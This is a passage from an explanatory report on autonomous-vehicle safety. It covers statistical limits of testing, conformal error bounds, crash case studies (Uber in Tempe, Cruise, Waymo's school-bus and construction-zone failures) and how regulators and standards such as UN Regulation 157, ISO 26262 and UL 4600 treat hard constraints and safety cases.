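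The same formula can test Mobileye's claim that redundancy cuts the hours of recordings needed from about 10⁹ to about 10⁵. Under that claim, each system can fail about 3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. If 1% of those failures are shared, both systems fail together at least 3 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is 300 times the target of 10⁻⁹ and close to the death rate of human drivers. To meet the target, no more than one failure in 30,000 can be shared.

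Recordings of 10⁵ hours would contain about three failures of each system, far too few to estimate such a small share. By the 3/n rule, testers would have to examine 90,000 failures without finding a shared one to show that the share is that small. At three failures per 100,000 hours, collecting them would take 3 billion hours, as long as testing the two systems together. So 10⁵ hours can establish how often each system fails, but not that the failures are independent, which Mobileye's conclusion also requires.

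Engineers can still find other support for the assumption that the two systems fail independently. Radar and cameras work on different physical principles, and radar works in fog that blocks a camera's view. Developers can also test for shared causes of failure by recording in fog, low sun and spray and checking whether both systems fail together. This evidence is a good reason to fit two systems, but it is weaker support for a number as small as one in 30,000, because developers can test only the shared causes they think of.

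Redundancy also causes more false alarms. It protects the person only if the car brakes when either system detects someone, so a false detection by either one will make the car brake.

### Conformal prediction

Another approach is to accept that perception makes errors and try to bound their size. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses past errors to compute a bound on the next one. The program that translated instructions into temporal logic with a chosen success rate also used it.

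Suppose engineers have n recorded situations in which they know the true distance to the car ahead. They calculate perception's error in each one and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − α, they take the error at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 999 recordings and α = 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the car subtracts 1.2 metres from every measured distance before it checks the safe gap. The method works because a new error, if it comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it has a 99% chance of being among the first 990. Nobody has to know how the network works or what pattern its errors follow.

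But 99% is a low standard for driving. A car that measures the distance ten times a second makes 36,000 measurements an hour, and on average 360 of them would have errors larger than the bound. A stricter bound needs more data. For α = 10⁻⁵, engineers need at least 99,999 recordings, and with exactly that many, the bound is the largest error in the recordings.

The probability is also an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the driving is at night, the bound could hold 99.9% of the time by day and only 91% at night, and still reach 99% overall. Engineers can calculate a separate bound for night driving if they have enough recordings of it, but a bound calculated from driving in Phoenix may not hold in snow.

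A missed pedestrian is a more basic problem, because there is no measured distance to subtract an error bound from. Engineers could count each miss as an infinite error, but the bound is then infinite whenever misses are more common than the chosen probability allows. An infinite bound is correct in that case, but it leaves the car unable to drive.

### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

A car can also detect someone while its software fails to allow for what she is doing. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her. At the moment of detection, the car was travelling at 45 mph and was more than 100 metres away. Braking at 6 m/s², it could have stopped in 34 metres.

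The software first classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a cyclist. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and from a goal typical of its type. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was moving sideways across the road.

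She was also crossing where there was no crosswalk, and Smart Cities Dive reports that this is why the system did not predict that she would cross. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. Signs on the central reservation told pedestrians not to cross, but a brick pattern there looked like a path.

Some safety filters could repeat this mistake. Pek and colleagues' guarantee of legal safety holds as long as other road users follow the rules, but the woman in Tempe was breaking Arizona law. Such a filter has to stop assuming that a person will follow the rules as soon as she visibly breaks one. The Uber system had more than five seconds to do this.

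Uber had also left out a rule for crashes that the car could no longer avoid. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed it to leave hard braking to the human operator when braking could only make a crash less severe. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 20 mph instead of 39. Under Censi and colleagues' proposal to score collisions by their energy, braking would still have been the better choice. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

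The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while she streamed a television show on her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. A strict rule in the software was therefore only one of several things that could have saved the pedestrian. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have recognised her and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made this claim about its own software after its engineers had studied the crash in detail.

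### Cautious assumptions about hidden people

Developers can guard against missing assumptions by making the software assume more. An object with an uncertain label could be a person who may walk in any direction, and there could be a child behind every parked van. The car then has to be able to stop before the nearest place where somebody might appear. If that place is s metres ahead, the speed v must satisfy

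vρ + v²/(2b) ≤ s,

where ρ is the response time and b is the braking rate, as in RSS. With a response time of half a second and braking of 8 m/s², the car may do 33 km/h if s is 10 metres, but only 21 km/h if s is 5 metres.

This rule protects people hidden from the car's view, because the car only needs to know which parts of the road it can see. It does not help if the perception system marks a visible patch of road as empty when someone is standing there.

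Taken literally, the assumption would also require cars to drive below 7 km/h on a street lined with parked cars, because a child could run out one metre ahead of the bumper at any moment. Developers have to decide how fast a hidden child might run and how likely one is to be there, and they accept some crashes unless they assume the worst case.

A car can obey the posted speed limit and still be going too fast for the conditions on the street. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. The regulator, NHTSA, is investigating not only whether the car kept to the speed limit but also whether it was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians nearby.

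### Cruise's pull-over

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but also hit her. It stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise explained in its recall report the following month that the software had mistaken the crash for a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after such a collision, which is the usual way to reach a minimal risk condition. The manoeuvre could pass checks for a clear path, low speed and a legal place to stop, and still be the wrong response to this crash.

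Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one. A stricter rule would forbid a car to move after any collision until a human had looked at the camera images. The software could follow that rule without recognising what the car had hit. But after a light scrape on a motorway, the car would sit in a fast lane until someone had checked the images. A narrower rule, "never move with a person under the car", avoids this problem, but it needs a sensor that can detect somebody there.

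### Monitors for leaving the operating domain

If a rule suits only some situations, a monitor can check whether the car is still inside its operational design domain, and restrict or stop the car if it isn't.

Waymo took a similar approach to floods. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, with nobody aboard, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. This time the car detected the hazard correctly but responded too weakly. Waymo narrowed the operating domain that day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

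Waymo could narrow the domain within hours, without retraining a network or proving anything about it. But the restriction covered only faster roads, and weather forecasts can't predict flooding from a burst water main. Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

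A monitor would not have helped in the Uber crash either. Uber allowed its system to drive at night and at up to 45 mph on that route, so the car never left its domain. Companies define these domains by roads, speeds and weather, so a car in San Francisco with a person under it can still be inside its domain. Companies could add finer conditions, but the monitor would then have to detect the person under the car, and like any perception system, it would sometimes fail.

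### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's failures with school buses are harder to excuse, because the rule is clear and the company knew it. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Waymo's cars often slowed down or stopped, but then drove on while the signals were still active. In Austin, Texas, one did so while a student was crossing the street.

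Waymo gives the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software also had a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting for a bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path. So the car broke one rule to follow another. A hard constraint against moving past a bus with active signals would have prevented this, because no other rule could have overridden it.

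The feature already existed, but the failure appeared only after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. An unchanged rule began to produce illegal driving because one of its inputs had changed. This supports the worry of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that an update can undo part of a safety record. Waymo's onboard validation layer, which the company describes as checking trajectories against traffic laws, also failed to prevent the violations. It may have had no rule about school buses or relied on the same mistaken judgement.

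The first event that Waymo traced to this cause happened on 22 September 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. A week later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo about 19 violations that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). She also asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted.

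By 5 December the district had counted 20 violations, and schools in Atlanta had counted six. The district told NHTSA that five of its 20 had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, because installation took 12 days. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It reported no collisions and linked 12 police citations to the fault, so some of the other violations may have had different causes.

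### A wrong answer from a human

One later violation had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up students. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the company's cars. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

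The software may have followed its rule here, because the rule applies only to a bus with active signals and a human assistant had just told it there were none. The assistant's answer is another input that can be wrong, although developers often treat a human as the last safeguard. Waymo could let assistants make a car more cautious but never less. That would have kept this car in place, but a car that mistook an ordinary parked bus for one with active signals could then wait for hours.

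Human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Of the six vehicles that did, NTSB describes only the Waymo car as automated. Waymo said after its correction that its cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. That could be true even though the cars still broke the rule.

### What the recall query means

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the correction had been adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA said it opened the query because "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. NHTSA has not concluded that the correction failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March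 2026.

Neither statement shows how well the correction worked. The period after it was longer than the period before, and the fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone, so most of the incidents could fall after the correction even if violations per mile had dropped sharply. Waymo's count also has weaknesses, because police can cite only violations that somebody notices, and schools were closed for the summer during part of those months.

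If the rule is now a hard constraint, the software always keeps a car stopped for a bus with active signals, so every remaining violation must come from a wrong input, as the one on 12 January apparently did. Waymo could publish the cause of each violation since November 2025, which would show the public more clearly than a violation rate whether the rule is a hard constraint.

### Do corrections after incidents work?

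Revising the rules after each failure has one great advantage over teaching human drivers, because a whole fleet can get the new rules in two weeks. But Waymo's experience with motorway construction zones is a discouraging test of this method.

After the six events in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards, or both. The second explanation resembles the one for the school buses, where a reasonable rule also took priority over a more important one.

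Waymo restricted motorway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June. The software recognises construction zones better, gives them a higher priority, and slows the car if it may be in one. The cars started returning to motorways on 25 June. On 5 November three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on a motorway in San Francisco.

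California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company then suspended motorway rides in every city that had them, but continued tests with a human behind the wheel. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zones on Route 101.

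A partial correction can look complete for a long time. If a fleet had one such incident a month and new software prevented 90% of them, the fleet would have a 61% chance of going five months without another. Corrections also mainly address failures that have already happened, and the first failure of a new kind may be fatal.

The California regulator will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. A proof that the planner never enters a marked construction zone would provide only part of that evidence, because the cars also have to detect the zone.

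## What do regulators and standards require?

Regulators can prescribe how a driverless car must behave, such as keeping a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead, and test whether it does. They can also require the developer to argue, with evidence, that the whole system is acceptably safe. The main rules that governments adopted in 2026 rely mostly on the developer's argument, and none is known to require a hard constraint inside the software.

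### Prescribed behaviour in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on roads without pedestrians or oncoming traffic, while a driver stays ready to take over. The original text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), limited these systems to 60 km/h. The amended version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

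Up to 60 km/h, the minimum following distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap, which rises from 1.0 second at walking pace to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. Lorries and buses need longer gaps. The last column gives the RSS distance for comparison, assuming a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader.

| Speed | Regulation 157, cars | Regulation 157, lorries and buses | RSS |
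|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6.7 m | 8.9 m | 6.5 m |
| 40 km/h | 15.6 m | 22.2 m | 16.4 m |
| 60 km/h | 26.7 m | 40.0 m | 30.2 m |

The regulation's distances for cars are close to the RSS distances at low speed, but at 60 km/h it allows a gap 3.5 metres shorter. It separately requires the car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can. Under the RSS assumptions above, a car 26.7 metres behind would have to brake at about 4.4 m/s² to avoid the collision.

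Above 60 km/h the table does not apply, and the car must keep whatever distance national law requires. German law gives no figure, so in Germany the manufacturer again has to choose one.

Even below 60 km/h, the gap may temporarily fall below the minimum distance if another vehicle cuts in. The car must then restore the gap at the next opportunity "without any harsh braking", unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre. A safety filter that braked hard every time the gap fell below the minimum would therefore break the regulation.

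Another formula determines when the car must avoid a collision with a vehicle that cuts in at a lower, constant speed. The test uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed, v_rel. The car must avoid the crash if

time to collision > v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35,

in seconds, with v_rel in m/s. The regulation measures this time when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and the rule applies only if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

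Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a van travelling at 18 m/s moves in front of it. The difference in speed is 12 m/s, so the threshold is 1 + 0.35 = 1.35 seconds, or a gap of 16.2 metres. That is the distance the car needs if it closes on the van for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the van cuts in 20 metres ahead, the car must avoid it. If the van cuts in 10 metres ahead, the regulation does not require the car to avoid a crash, but the car must still try to reduce the risk.

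The formula has no term for grip. On a wet road where the tyres deliver only 4.9 m/s², the same manoeuvre needs 18.9 metres, so the car would have to start braking earlier, while the van was still moving over.

Under the regulation's rules for lane changes, if the sensors detect nothing behind the car in the next lane, the car must assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond their range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The car may move over only if the assumed vehicle could avoid coming too close by braking at no more than 3 m/s². This rule effectively sets a minimum sensor range. On a road with a limit of 130 km/h, a car doing 80 km/h would need sensors that reach at least 113 metres behind it.

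The regulation also requires the car to comply with national traffic rules and to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. The collision requirement is almost the same as the fifth rule of RSS. But the car may, within set limits, cross a lane marking to let an ambulance through or to get round an obstacle that partly blocks its lane.

Prescribed behaviour is easy to test, because a laboratory can drive a van in front of the car, 12 m/s slower than the car, and observe how the car responds. But no list of tests covers everything that happens on a motorway, let alone in a city. The 2021 text covered some unlisted situations by requiring the car to reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. The manufacturer must also explain its overall approach to safety to the inspectors, which is already a step towards a safety case.

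### How a safety case works

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a safety case as consisting of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A developer might claim that its car will not run into the vehicle ahead. It could then divide this into smaller claims: the planner always leaves the RSS distance, perception measures that distance to within a metre, and the brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s². A proof can support the claim about the planner, but the other two need recordings and track tests.

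A safety case is useful because it can cover hazards that no regulator thought to list. Its main weakness is that its argument can be persuasive and still omit something important. Waymo uses safety cases to approve its software, yet its cars passed stopped school buses, and the recall query about the correction is still open. The quality of a safety case therefore depends on the people who check it, and it needs updating when the cars do something it did not cover.

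### What the technical standards cover

Developers use technical standards to build safety cases. These standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. If a driverless car hits a cyclist at dusk, five standards are relevant to different parts of the explanation.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable, a memory chip that corrupts the image or a programming mistake. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily those involved could control it. Ratings run from A to D, and at level D the target for dangerous random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The standard sets no such target for software mistakes, but requires careful development and testing to prevent them. ISO 26262 does not apply if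 the camera and software work as designed but fail to recognise a cyclist.

ISO 21448 covers that failure. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers should make known hazardous scenarios safe, for example by improving sensors or keeping the car off certain roads. They should also search for unknown hazardous scenarios through simulation and road tests, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The closed motorway ramps in Phoenix became a known hazard for Waymo in April 2026, but construction zones remained hazardous after that.

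Hard constraints are most useful for known scenarios, because somebody has to write the rule. A general rule, such as keeping a stopping distance from every detected object, can still cover some unknown scenarios.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the two older standards to cover machine learning in vehicles. It addresses problems such as training data that contains too few cyclists at dusk. It asks developers to set safety requirements for the learned component, choose suitable data, test the result and keep monitoring it after release. It sets no minimum accuracy and leaves developers to decide whether a network needs a constraint layer, a safety filter or neither.

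UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers the safety case. Its principal author, Philip Koopman, also worked on the study of braking assumptions in RSS. The standard lists many topics that a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address, so an assessor could question the omission of one, such as driving at dusk, from the developer's argument. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements that show whether the argument still holds once the cars are in service. It does not set an acceptable crash rate or specify tests.

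IEEE 2846, from 2022, lists the assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake or how fast a pedestrian may move. It does not set their values, so two developers can both follow the standard and still program their vehicles to keep different distances.

### What national and UN rules demand

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains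 that signatories should begin bringing a global regulation into national law, but may decline if they give written reasons.

The drafts required a driverless system to comply with traffic laws, be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. According to a March session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on tests with fixed pass marks.

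Nobody has set a numerical standard for the competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, using data on real drivers, models of good behaviour or both. They would also have to select any driver data carefully. Careful selection matters for a comparison like Waymo's, because its benchmark includes careless drivers as well as careful ones.

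Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish safety principles that make approved vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The law judges human driving by the same standard, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. *Automated vehicles* explains that the government will use the principles to decide which vehicles may go on the road. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the June 2026 draft had ten principles and that one of the themes behind them is obeying traffic rules.

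The Act, however, defines driving "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Britain therefore treats both legality and safety as levels of risk. This is more realistic, since no developer can show that a car with imperfect perception will never miss a red light. Under this definition, an occasional violation does not by itself prove that an approved vehicle falls short of the standard.

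In mid-2026, the United States had no federal statute on the safety of driverless cars. The main proposal is the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced on 5 February (U.S. Congress, *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research In Vehicle Evolution Act*, 2026). It would require a safety case showing that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury (BillTrack50, 2026). Manufacturers could certify these safety cases themselves, according to a legal analysis cited by Smart Cities Dive. Self-certified cases would be weaker evidence than cases that an independent assessor has to accept.

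A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 (Congress Docket, 2026). By June the full committee had passed some of its vehicle legislation, including a wider Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (Holland & Knight, 2026). Meanwhile, NHTSA can still demand recalls of cars with safety defects. Tesla's recall of its rolling-stop function shows that deliberately illegal driving can count as such a defect.

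California acts on individual violations. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer, under the *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The DMV then investigates. If the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit (The Washington Times, 2026).

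A single traffic violation is enough to trigger one of these notices, even if average compliance is good. However, an officer must witness the violation, and the penalty is discretionary.

China published its first mandatory standard for cars that drive themselves, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026). It covers both systems that need a human to take over on request and systems that do not. IGARR's *China* (2026) says it combines technical requirements, tests and an assessment of the safety case. China's delegate told the UN working party in January that the national rules were based on the draft global regulation, with more detailed provisions, so they probably require both compliance with traffic law and a level of safety, as the UN drafts do.

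### Does any of this require a hard constraint?

Regulation 157's duty to comply with traffic rules comes closest to a hard constraint, because it applies at all times and specifies no acceptable error rate. But the duty covers the car's behaviour on the road, so a proof about the planner cannot establish compliance by itself. Inspectors check compliance through documents and a limited number of tests. A manufacturer could satisfy them with an end-to-end network and no rule layer, if its evidence were good enough.

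The UN's safety-case approach and the five technical standards also leave the design to the developer. China appears to take a similar approach to hardware. Its draft standard did not require lidar, despite rumours that it would (Ian from GCEV, 2026, *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*).

Regulators have good reason not to require hard constraints. To require one, a regulator would have to write the exact rule, choose its numbers and foresee its exceptions, and a mistake would affect every manufacturer at once. The drawback is that a developer without hard constraints has to rely on testing to show that its network rarely breaks a rule, and testing is weak evidence about rare events.

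A developer with a hard constraint can strengthen part of the safety case by proving that the planner never chooses a following distance below the RSS minimum, whatever the network proposes. The developer then lists the assumptions that the proof needs, and each becomes a separate claim with its own evidence.

Suppose the developer assumes that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s², and wants to claim with 95% confidence that one brakes harder than this less than once in 100,000 hours of driving. By the 3/n rule, it needs 300,000 hours of recordings in which no vehicle does so. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would collect these in a month. If a vehicle does brake harder, the developer can raise the assumed value or include the exception in its estimate of the remaining risk. The draft global regulation already required manufacturers to monitor their cars in service and use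 what they learn to revise their list of hazards, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

A proof about a safety filter still holds after the network is retrained, so an assessor reviewing an update can concentrate on whether perception has become worse. Without a filter, the assessor has to check again how often the new network follows other vehicles too closely.

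A hard constraint is much less useful for showing that the car drives like a competent and careful human. Careful drivers slow down outside a school at drop-off time even when the road ahead is clear, but a developer must decide how much slower is careful enough before making that a strict rule.
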